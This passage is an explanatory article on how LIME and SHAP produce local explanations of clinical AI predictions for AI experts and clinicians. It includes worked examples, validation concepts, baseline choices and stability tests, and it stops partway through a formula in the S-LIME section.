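# Explaining individual predictions of medical AI to AI experts and to clinicians

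## What a local explanation is and who reads it

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. Older models are regression equations, often short enough to print on a card. Many newer ones are built with machine learning, and no person can follow their arithmetic from input to output. Since about 2016, researchers have developed methods that produce local explanations, which explain why a model gave its prediction for one particular patient, usually by listing the features of the case that pushed the prediction up or down. AI experts, who build, validate or audit models, can read hundreds of local explanations, while a clinician treating a patient with the model's help reads one and then has to act. Researchers disagree about whether these two groups need separately designed explanations, and some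 doubt that clinicians need explanations at all.

### A patient on the ward

Consider a 68-year-old woman on a surgical ward, two days after a bowel operation. At 4 p.m., a nurse records her vital signs. The patient is breathing 26 times a minute, needs oxygen through a mask, and has lower blood pressure than she did that morning. The ward's warning model estimates a 40% risk that she will deteriorate within 24 hours.

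The woman is invented, but hospitals have models like this one. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 97 inputs, including vital signs and their trends, laboratory values, age, time of day and nurses' documentation. It produces a new score whenever an observation enters the electronic health record. "Deterioration" means that the patient dies on the ward or moves to intensive care within 24 hours. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the model.

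A risk of 40% would be alarming. Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, and in the main validation of eCARTv5, deterioration followed only 14.2% of the scores above the high-risk threshold. (The comparison is loose because eCARTv5 gives a score from 0 to 100, not a percentage.) The 40% is also partly a forecast of what her own doctors will decide, because a move to intensive care counts as deterioration. Churpek and colleagues could not separate expected transfers from unexpected ones.

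### Black boxes and readable models

Hospitals used warning scores long before they had machine learning. A nurse can work out the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) by hand. Each vital sign earns points according to how abnormal it is, and the points are added up, so the nurse can see which vital signs produced a total of 7. eCARTv5 is a gradient-boosted model, which adds together the outputs of many decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. A breathing rate of 26 affects the sum through many trees at once, and it may matter much more in a patient on oxygen than in one who isn't. An engineer could print out every step, but nobody could keep all the steps in mind at once. In medicine, "black box" usually means a model that is too complex to follow in this way, although some vendors also keep their models secret.

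A hospital can get an explanation in two ways. It can use a model that is readable by design, such as a points score or a short decision tree, which serves as its own explanation. Or it can keep the complex model and run a second method on it afterwards, which yields a post hoc explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of models that are readable by design, argues that review papers have universally failed to distinguish the two. The distinction matters because a post hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation and can misdescribe the model, which cannot happen when the model is its own explanation.

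Whether a hospital loses accuracy by choosing a readable model depends on the models available. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, with each score's threshold set to catch about half of the deteriorations. Deterioration followed 17.3% of the high readings from eCARTv5, 9.5% of those from NEWS, 6.9% of those from the Rothman Index and 6.3% of those from the Epic Deterioration Index. NEWS, a sum that a nurse can do by hand, therefore beat the last two, which are proprietary AI scores, but eCARTv5, a complex model, beat NEWS by a wide margin. The paper lists an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that obtained the clearance for eCART, which is a reason for others to repeat the comparison. The case for post hoc explanation is strongest for a model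 like eCARTv5, whose complexity seems to improve accuracy. Churpek and colleagues call such models difficult to interpret and want clinicians to have some account of which variables drive an individual patient's risk.

In a local explanation for the woman on the ward, her fast breathing might add 16 percentage points to the average risk of 4%, her need for oxygen 13 and her falling blood pressure 9, while her normal heart rate might subtract 2. Each of these four contributions is a feature attribution. A group-level explanation summarises what drove the predictions for a defined set of patients, such as everyone recovering from bowel surgery, often by averaging their local explanations. A whole-model explanation summarises which features matter across all patients. For eCARTv5, the most important feature is the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, followed by the oxygen delivered,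 the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours and the heart rate. This ranking could be correct and still be a poor guide to one patient, whose risk might come mostly from a laboratory value far down the list.

The best-known methods for local explanations are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of the case, and SHAP, which divides the difference between the prediction and a baseline among the features. SHAP is used more often in practice. In *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024) reviewed 76 studies that applied post hoc methods to health records and found SHAP in 63 and LIME in 8.

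### What validation settles and what it leaves open

Someone should check that a model predicts well before anyone explains its predictions. Technical validation tests, on data from many patients, whether a model's predictions are accurate and calibrated, and whether they hold up in new settings. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several properties that people loosely call accuracy.

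Discrimination is the extent to which the model gives higher risks to patients who have the event than to patients who do not. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing every risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the predictions would be far too low.

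Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 40 in 100 patients with a 40% predicted risk of deterioration should deteriorate. A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

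External validation repeats these checks on patients from another place or time. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) contrasts it with internal validation, which uses the developers' own patient population and mainly catches overfitting. The eCARTv5 team developed their model at seven hospitals in Illinois and validated it at 21 hospitals in four other states. The AUROC was 0.834 overall and ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across three health systems. It was 0.828 when they followed new patients prospectively. Calibration was close at lower scores, but at higher scores more patients deteriorated than the model predicted.

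Suppose the ward model passes all of this, and exactly 40 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40% deteriorate. Suppose that in one such group of 100, 50 patients are breathing fast because they are in pain, and 10 of them deteriorate. The other 50 are breathing fast because the bowel has leaked, and 30 of them deteriorate. The model is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but its prediction of 40% is too high for the patients in pain, whose risk was 20%, and too low for those with a leak, whose risk was 60%.

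Van Calster and colleagues call agreement at each level of predicted risk moderate calibration. Strong calibration requires agreement for every combination of input values, which they consider unachievable in practice. Even strong calibration would not help in the example if the leak had left no trace in the recorded data, because a model can give different predictions only to patients whose inputs differ.

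The problem also occurs in real models. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six inputs. The AUROCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84. For one patient, logistic regression gave a risk of 36%, a neural network 37% and a random forest 3%. The random forest was visibly miscalibrated, which a competent validator would have caught, but the smaller disagreements are harder to dismiss. Three of the models had an AUROC of 0.84 and reasonable calibration, and they gave another patient risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%. The study classified patients as having a clot or not at a threshold of 2%, so that patient's classification would have depended on the choice of model.

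Sampling adds further error. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) used data from only 500 patients to fit a model that predicts death after a heart attack. One person's estimated risk was 24%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 8% to 58%.

A local explanation can show which inputs produced a prediction, so that someone who knows more about the patient can compare them with what they know. But an accurate explanation does not make the prediction correct. Explanations of the random forest's 3% and the regression's 36% could both describe their models perfectly, and at least one of the predictions would still be badly off.

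### The two readers' questions

| | AI expert | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model work, what does it rely on, and where does it fail? | Should I act on this 40% for this patient? |
| Patients in view | Thousands, most with known outcomes | One, with the outcome still to come |
| Time | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Knowledge besides the prediction | Training data, code, validation results | Examination, history, the patient's wishes |
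| Possible action | Retrain, restrict or withdraw the model | Examine again, order a scan, call intensive care, or wait |

AI experts worry that a model may score well for the wrong reasons. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. A model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays had relied on marks specific to each hospital instead of signs of disease. Another model had learned that patients with asthma have a lower risk of complications, but those patients did well because doctors treated them aggressively. Experts find such faults by looking for patterns across many patients, and each local explanation is one data point.

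The doctor who goes to the woman's bed has a different problem, because the model's inputs leave out what the doctor can learn there. The woman may have just walked back from the bathroom with her painkiller an hour late, or her abdomen may be rigid and her skin grey. If she has just walked and the explanation ranks breathing rate first, the doctor can see that the largest contribution comes from a measurement taken right after the walk, and can count again in ten minutes. This is about the best case for giving her doctor a local explanation, but a doctor who looked at the chart would have noticed the breathing rate anyway.

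She also needs a threshold for action, which the explanation does not provide. Van Calster and colleagues derive thresholds from the harms of each kind of mistake. Intervening at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. A visit from the intensive care team does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so a 40% risk is ample reason to ask for one. A second operation would probably need better grounds.

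*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) found the same division at a Zurich hospital that was designing a warning system for patients with bleeding around the brain. The developers wanted clinicians to understand the model, while the clinicians wanted to know, within minutes, whether its output made clinical sense. One physician pointed out that the system "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient". The study covers one hospital and one system. Only four of its 112 participants were developers, so it is stronger evidence about clinicians than about AI experts.

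### One explanation or two

The idea that explanations should depend on the reader is nearly as old as the explanation methods. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed, as hypotheses for experiments to test, that the need varies with several factors, including whether the user wants general patterns or the reasons for a specific decision. Another factor is time, which is shorter for a decision at the bedside than for a scientist who can spend hours on a model's output. The paper also listed the user's expertise, which affects how people group information and how much complexity they will accept.

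Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, proposed designing a different explanation for each of three groups: developers and AI researchers, domain experts (including doctors) and lay users. Developers would inspect the model and simulate it with simpler ones. Domain experts would question it through conversation or interactive graphics, in the vocabulary of their own field. Ribera and Lapedriza argue that the groups have different goals, that one explanation serving every goal would overwhelm people, and that a narrower explanation is easier to evaluate. They reviewed the literature but ran no experiment. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* makes a similar argument but proposes a different remedy. It argues that mathematical explanations help AI experts but don't give doctors all the information they need, including where the data came from, how well the model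 performs and how uncertain it is. Most of this information concerns the model, not the prediction for an individual patient.

The claim to test, then, is that AI experts and clinicians need separately designed explanations. It has two serious rivals.

A competing view is that a single design can serve both readers, with a quick summary on top and the detail underneath. Ribera and Lapedriza themselves cite the old rule of interface design that ends in "details-on-demand", and they expect domain experts to help developers find a system's failures, which is easier if both are looking at the same thing. Bienefeld and colleagues documented large differences between the two groups but still recommended systems that meet the goals of both. This view is stronger if clinicians can use the summary quickly and safely without the detail getting in the way.

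The other rival view is that clinicians don't need an explanation of the individual prediction, only a well-validated number and some guidance on how to use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim held that explanation is unnecessary where a problem is so well studied and validated in real use that people trust the system's decisions, even though the system is imperfect. Their examples included aircraft collision avoidance and sorting mail by postal code, which run without human intervention. The comparison is imperfect because a ward model has no effect until a person acts on its output. But if clinicians decide just as well from the number alone, there is little reason to design an explanation for them.

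## Computing a local explanation for one patient

An attribution such as "fast breathing, 16 points" depends on the settings used to calculate it, so two AI experts can get different numbers for the same prediction by the same model without either making a mistake. LIME and SHAP both alter parts of the patient's record and measure how the prediction changes. They differ in which alterations they make and in how they turn the results into one number per feature. A model with two inputs is enough to show these differences.

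### A model with two inputs

Suppose a model estimates the risk of deterioration from two yes-or-no signs, high lactate and low blood pressure. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) It gives these risks:

| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 5% | 10% |
| High lactate | 15% | 40% |

High lactate alone adds 10 percentage points to the starting risk of 5%, and low blood pressure alone adds 5. If the two effects added up, a patient with both signs would have a risk of 20%. The model predicts 40%, so the other 20 points come from the combination. An explanation with one number per sign has to allocate those 20 points, and the results below differ mostly in how they allocate them.

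### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works for any model that returns a prediction for a record, because it needs no access to the model's internals. Their first illustration is a patient whom a model classifies as having flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor decides whether that makes sense. The procedure has five steps:

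1. Make many copies of the patient's record, each with some features altered.
2. Run every copy through the complex model and record its prediction.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the patient.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted copies.
5. Report the coefficients of that linear model as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

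$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the patient's record, $f$ is the complex model and $g$ is a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the predictions of $f$ near the patient, and $\pi_x$ is the weighting that defines "near". The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the simple model with the lowest total. For linear models, the error term is a weighted sum of squares:

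$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, with a one for each of the patient's features that the copy keeps. $D$ is the distance between the copy and the patient, and the width $\sigma$ controls how fast the weights fall with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to infinity for any linear model with more than $K$ features and to zero otherwise, so an explanation can use at most $K$ features. Searching every set of $K$ features would take too long, so they select the features with lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then estimate the coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

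For the patient with both signs, the two-input model allows only four different copies: both signs, lactate only, blood pressure only, and neither. If all four have equal weight, each coefficient is a difference between two averages:

- Lactate: (40 + 15)/2 − (10 + 5)/2 = 27.5 − 7.5 = 20
- Blood pressure: (40 + 10)/2 − (15 + 5)/2 = 25 − 10 = 15

The intercept is 0, so the linear model gives this patient a risk of 0 + 20 + 15 = 35%, but the real model gives 40%. The linear model misses all four predictions by 5 points, because no linear model can reproduce the extra 20 points.

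LIME would normally give less weight to copies that differ more from the patient, for example 1 for the copy with both signs, 0.5 for each copy with a single sign and 0.1 for the copy with neither. In a weighted least-squares fit, the products of weight and error must sum to zero over all the copies, and also over the copies that share each sign. With four copies and two signs, the product must therefore have the same size, $k$, for every copy, and be positive for "both" and "neither" and negative for the single signs. Dividing by the weights gives errors of $k$, $-2k$, $-2k$ and $10k$. Their sizes must add up to the 20 points that the linear model leaves out, so $k+2k+2k+10k=20$ and $k=1.33$.

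| Copy | Weight | Model | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 1 | 40 | 38.7 | +1.3 |
| High lactate only | 0.5 | 15 | 17.7 | −2.7 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.5 | 10 | 12.7 | −2.7 |
| Neither sign | 0.1 | 5 | −8.3 | +13.3 |

The lactate coefficient is the fitted risk with both signs minus the fitted risk with low blood pressure only, 38.7 − 12.7 = 26. The blood pressure coefficient is 38.7 − 17.7 = 21. The fit is now close to the model for this patient but very poor for a patient with neither sign, for whom it gives a negative risk. With the same model and patient, shrinking the width further moves the coefficients toward 30 and 25, the drops in risk from removing one sign and leaving the other in place. Increasing the width returns them to 20 and 15.

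Vital signs are numbers, so LIME needs a rule for altering them. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the software's default rule. It divides each feature's range into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training patients. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from inside that bin. The coefficients then describe bins ("breathing rate above 20") instead of exact values. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for large numbers of copies, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the complex model's own when that model is linear, and features that the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero.

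They also proved that two patients who fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise. Suppose the top quarter of breathing rates on a ward begins at 21 breaths a minute. Patients breathing 22 and 36 times a minute would get the same explanation if their other features shared bins, even if the model gave the second patient twice the risk. Binning can also hide a feature's effect. In one test with a linear model, changing from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero, because the patient's values then fell in the middle bin and the effects of the bins on either side cancelled out.

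The default rule also picks each feature's bin independently, so it can produce copies that no patient could match, such as one whose average breathing rate for the day is higher than the day's maximum. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that the model is not guaranteed to behave on such copies as it does on real data.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP uses a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution may depend on who else is there, so it isn't obvious how to divide the profit. If the employees arrive one at a time, an employee's Shapley value is how much the profit rises when they arrive, averaged over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP, the features are the employees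 and the prediction is the profit.

For a model with $M$ features, which form the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\;\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

$S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are "present", so the difference on the right is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

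A present feature has the patient's own value. An absent feature needs some other value, which comes from the baseline. If the baseline is a patient with neither sign, whose risk is 5%, there are two orders of arrival, each with a weight of one half:

- Lactate: ½ × (15 − 5) + ½ × (40 − 10) = 5 + 15 = 20
- Blood pressure: ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (40 − 15) = 2.5 + 12.5 = 15

So each sign gets what it adds alone (10 and 5) plus half of the 20 points that come from the combination.

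Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule. They call its additivity property local accuracy:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The starting value $\phi_0$ is the prediction at the baseline, and adding the attributions to it always gives the patient's prediction. In the example, 5 + 20 + 15 = 40. LIME's linear fit does not guarantee this, and it gave 35% in the example. Lundberg and Lee proved that among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy two further conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present.

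This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it applies only after someone has defined what "absent" means. Suppose the baseline is a patient who already has low blood pressure and normal lactate, with a risk of 10%. Blood pressure is then low whether it counts as present or absent:

- Lactate: ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 10) = 30
- Blood pressure: ½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 40) = 0

Both answers satisfy all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, but one explains the gap from 5% to 40% and the other explains the gap from 10% to 40%.

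In practice, SHAP users mostly work with many baseline patients. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that the result equals the average of the attributions from each baseline separately. Imagine a ward where 70% of patients have neither sign, 10% have high lactate only, 10% have low blood pressure only and 10% have both. The average predicted risk is 10%. Measured against a patient with high lactate only, our patient's lactate gets 0 and her blood pressure gets 25, and measured against a patient with both signs, each gets 0. The averages are:

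- Lactate: 0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 17
- Blood pressure: 0.7 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 13

| Calculation | Starting value | High lactate | Low blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, baseline with neither sign | 5 | 20 | 15 | 40 |
| SHAP, baseline with low blood pressure | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| SHAP, whole ward as baseline | 10 | 17 | 13 | 40 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
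| LIME, weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 | −8.3 | 26 | 21 | 38.7 |

LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula, which gives infinite weight to the full patient and to the baseline. This forces the linear fit to match the baseline's 5% and the full patient's 40%, and gives coefficients of 20 and 15. The equal-weight LIME fit gives the same coefficients only because the model has just two features. With three or more, its coefficients can differ from the Shapley values.

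Splitting the combined effect equally is a convention, and there is an alternative for continuous measurements. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compares a patient without heart disease with one who has it, and follows the prediction as cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an exercise ECG measurement move from one patient's values to the other's. The combined effect of the three on the model's output was 0.0103. An equal split gives cholesterol a third of this, about +0.0034, while the path-following method gives it −0.0044. Both amounts are tiny, but they have opposite signs, which a reader would notice first.

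The computation the formula requires also grows quickly, because $M$ features form $2^M$ groups. The 97 inputs of eCARTv5 form about 1.6 × 10²⁹. Kernel SHAP, which uses the regression just described, estimates the attributions from a sample of the groups and works with any kind of model. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid sampling. It is the obvious choice for a gradient-boosted model, although it comes in two versions that treat absent features differently. Chen, Covert and colleagues count 24 algorithms for attributions of this kind.

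### The choices the expert makes

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main methods and concludes that every attribution relies on assumptions. It recommends that researchers report the settings along with the results. For a ward model, the choices that matter most are LIME's kernel width, the number of samples, SHAP's baseline and the treatment of correlated features.

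A narrow kernel width makes LIME give most weight to cases very similar to the patient. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a narrow width where the model's predictions bend sharply, since a straight line fits a sharp bend only over a short distance. A wider kernel gives more stable results. Garreau and von Luxburg found that coefficients shrank to zero at very small widths and that one changed sign as the width grew, so they advise large values and consider the software's default satisfactory.

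That default is not very local, however. For $d$ features, Garreau and von Luxburg give it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as $0.75\sqrt{d}$. In Garreau and von Luxburg's weighting formula, a copy that differs from the patient in every feature still gets 51% of the weight of an identical copy under the first value and 41% under the second, however many features there are. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* concludes that the default is not truly local, which seems right. In the two-input model, both values give about 22 for lactate and 17 for blood pressure if each combination counts once. These results are closer to the equal-weight answer than to the narrow one.

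The number of copies to sample is easier to choose. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, so it is best to use as many as computing time allows. A narrow width requires many more copies, because fewer of them are close enough to the patient to affect the result. Published settings still vary widely. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 copies and a width of 0.1, while LIME's own software uses 5,000 copies and, for any realistic number of features, a width well above 1. Extra copies reduce only the random part of the error, not the error caused by a badly chosen width or by impossible patients among the copies.

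The baseline deserves the most thought in a hospital, because it determines what the patient is compared with. A single baseline patient is easy to understand, but *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use one only when there is an informative reference value. Otherwise, the choice can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example in which the baseline sets every feature to zero. A man's sex got an attribution of 0 when male was coded as 0, but −10 when male was coded as 1 in an otherwise identical model.

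Using a sample of all patients as the baseline avoids picking one person and makes the starting value an average risk, a familiar quantity. But Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the "average" patient may not represent a typical clinical case, and the comparison may not be one that any clinician would make. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of dying within 15 years. His age and sex dominated the explanation when they compared him with the general population. When they compared him with other older men instead, the effect of sex disappeared, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more because he was more active than most men his age. They recommend grouping baseline patients by features that can't be changed, such as age and sex. This suits a clinician who already knows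 that the patient is old. The general population is a better baseline for an AI expert who wants to know how heavily the model relies on age.

Researchers sometimes choose a baseline for technical reasons. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) used clinical data in which 8.8% of the original baseline patients had the outcome. Raising that share to 50% removed most of the values that didn't fit the overall pattern and changed the ranking of the features, although the most and least important ones stayed roughly the same. However, the starting value then no longer reflects the average risk among real patients, which makes such a baseline awkward for clinicians to use.

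For the woman on the surgical ward, a sensible baseline would be other patients two days after a bowel operation. Her own record from that morning could also serve as the baseline. The attributions would then add up to the rise in her predicted risk since the morning, which may be closer to what her doctor wants to know.

When features are correlated, the explanation depends on how absent values are filled in. Marginal Shapley values draw them from the baseline patients regardless of this patient's other values. This can combine values that never occur together, but a feature the model doesn't use always gets zero. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from patients who resemble this one on the features already present. The combinations are realistic, but the calculation is harder and features the model doesn't use can get credit. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a mortality model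 that didn't use body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. They consider marginal values better for debugging. An explanation that listed a measurement the model had never received would also badly mislead a clinician.

The other question is whether to group features. A ward model may use the latest breathing rate, the highest of the past day and the trend, and listing their contributions separately can make breathing look unimportant. SHAP attributions are additive, so the expert can sum them. Chen, Lundberg and Lee did this for genes in the same biological pathway and suggest laboratory measurements as another natural group. Grouping shortens the list, and it can also avoid having to divide a combined effect between features. If lactate and blood pressure become one item called "circulation",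 that item gets the full 35 points, including the 20 from their combined effect. But grouping can hide large contributions that offset each other, since +12 and −10 sum to +2.

Another easily overlooked setting is the scale of the risk being explained. Many models compute risk in log-odds before converting it to a probability, and SHAP can explain either. With the 5% baseline, the two signs get 1.50 and 1.04 in log-odds instead of 20 and 15 percentage points. Chen, Lundberg and Lee observe that people without technical training often find probabilities easier to understand.

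All these choices change the explanation while the prediction stays at 40%, and later measurements on real models found that explanations often disagree.

### What the numbers do not mean

An attribution of 15 points for low blood pressure does not mean that correcting the blood pressure would lower the risk, or even the model's prediction, by 15 points. If a nurse enters a normal blood pressure for the patient with both signs, the prediction falls 25 points, from 40% to 15%. The 15 is an average over two orders of arrival, and only one of them matches what the nurse did. Sarpong and Commey list a similar misreading, that one more unit of a feature changes the prediction by the amount of its attribution.

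Chen, Covert and colleagues explain that marginal Shapley values describe interventions only on the model's inputs. They don't show what would happen to the patient. A drug that raises blood pressure would bring the prediction down to 15% as soon as someone recorded the new reading, but if a leaking bowel had caused the low pressure, it would still be leaking. The model's 15% is based on patients whose pressure was normal without the drug, and its training data may have included few patients like her.

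In the explanation for the woman on the ward, her need for oxygen added 13 points. Taking off her mask and recording that she was breathing room air would probably lower her predicted risk, because patients without a mask are usually less ill, but it would harm her. The model uses the mask as a sign of how sick the clinicians think she is, and the attribution describes that use correctly.

Even the direction of an attribution can contradict medical knowledge. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses simulated data in which a model predicts diabetes from blood glucose and recent carbohydrate intake. High glucose gets a positive attribution, as expected, but high carbohydrate intake gets a negative one. If the patient has just eaten a lot of carbohydrate, the meal explains the high glucose, so diabetes is less likely. This reasoning is sound for interpreting a blood test, but a patient who took it as dietary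 advice would wrongly conclude that eating more carbohydrate protects against diabetes.

Researchers make this mistake too, or come close to it. Caterson and colleagues found that most of the 76 health-record studies they reviewed emphasised using explanation methods for causal reasoning, especially for COVID-19, when doctors knew little about the disease. Attributions can suggest a hypothesis about causes, but testing it requires a trial or a study designed to estimate causal effects. Some versions of Shapley values incorporate causal knowledge, but they require a diagram of which features cause which. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider such diagrams unknown in the vast majority of applications.

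The size of an attribution also doesn't show whether a value is abnormal. Our patient's low blood pressure got an attribution of 0 when compared with the baseline patient who also had low blood pressure. A doctor who took that to mean the blood pressure was normal would miss a sign of shock. The usual baseline is a sample of the patients in the hospital's data, many of whom are ill, and LIME's four bins also depend on which patients are in the training data. If the data came from a ward full of feverish patients, a temperature of 38°C could fall in a middle bin.

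An expert who wants attributions to reflect departures from health has to choose a baseline that represents health. *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* describes a model that estimates biological age from blood tests. The model's attributions compare each patient with healthy people of about the same age, which required modifying the standard SHAP procedure. Even then, an attribution measures how much a departure changes the model's estimate, so a laboratory value far outside its normal range will receive an attribution near zero if the model makes little use of it.

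## Checking the explanation and the model before release

Before a hospital uses explanations on the ward, its AI experts need to test whether they describe the model correctly. The experts can use the explanations to look for faults in the model itself only after this testing. Suppose an explanation lists the time of day as a major reason for a patient's risk. Until the experts have tested the explanation method, they can't tell whether the model depends on the time of day or the method has produced noise.

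### Running the calculation again

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can give two different lists. Kernel SHAP also involves chance, because it samples groups of features and often a set of baseline patients. The simplest test is to repeat the calculation many times and compare the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images of documents, defines consistency as the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

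$$\text{Consistency}(x)=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{1\le a<b\le R}\rho_s\bigl(\xi^{(a)}(x),\,\xi^{(b)}(x)\bigr)$$

$R$ is the number of runs, and $\xi^{(a)}(x)$ is the set of attributions that run $a$ gives for case $x$. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho_s$, is 1 if two runs put the features in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A correlation over all the features can be high even when the top of the list keeps changing, and a clinician would probably see only the top. Many studies therefore compare the top features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five features that share three have an index of 3/7, or 0.43.

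Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured LIME's stability this way in *S-LIME*. They trained a neural network to predict sepsis from the intensive care records of 15,309 patients. The network used 25 measurements at 24 time points, which LIME treated as 600 separate features. They then used LIME to explain the predictions for two patients 20 times each, with 1,000 altered copies per run. They did the same with S-LIME, their more stable version of LIME.

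| Leading features compared | LIME, patient 1 | LIME, patient 2 | S-LIME, patient 1 | S-LIME, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.78 |

When each list has one feature, the index is 1 if the two runs give the same feature and 0 if they don't, so an average of 0.37 means that two runs had the same leading feature 37% of the time. For lists of five, an average of 0.26 corresponds to about two shared features. A doctor who reopened either patient's record would usually have seen a different main reason for the same prediction.

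These results cover only two patients and used 1,000 copies, a fifth of the LIME software's default, so they show how bad the problem can get rather than how bad it usually is. Zhou and colleagues found LIME more stable on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Over 100 runs, three features were always in the top five, while the other two varied.

S-LIME works by deciding how many copies each patient needs. LIME picks its features one at a time, each time taking the feature most correlated with whatever the linear model has not yet explained. S-LIME tests whether the best candidate's lead over the runner-up is larger than chance would produce. If it isn't, the number of copies rises from $n$ to

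$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2$$

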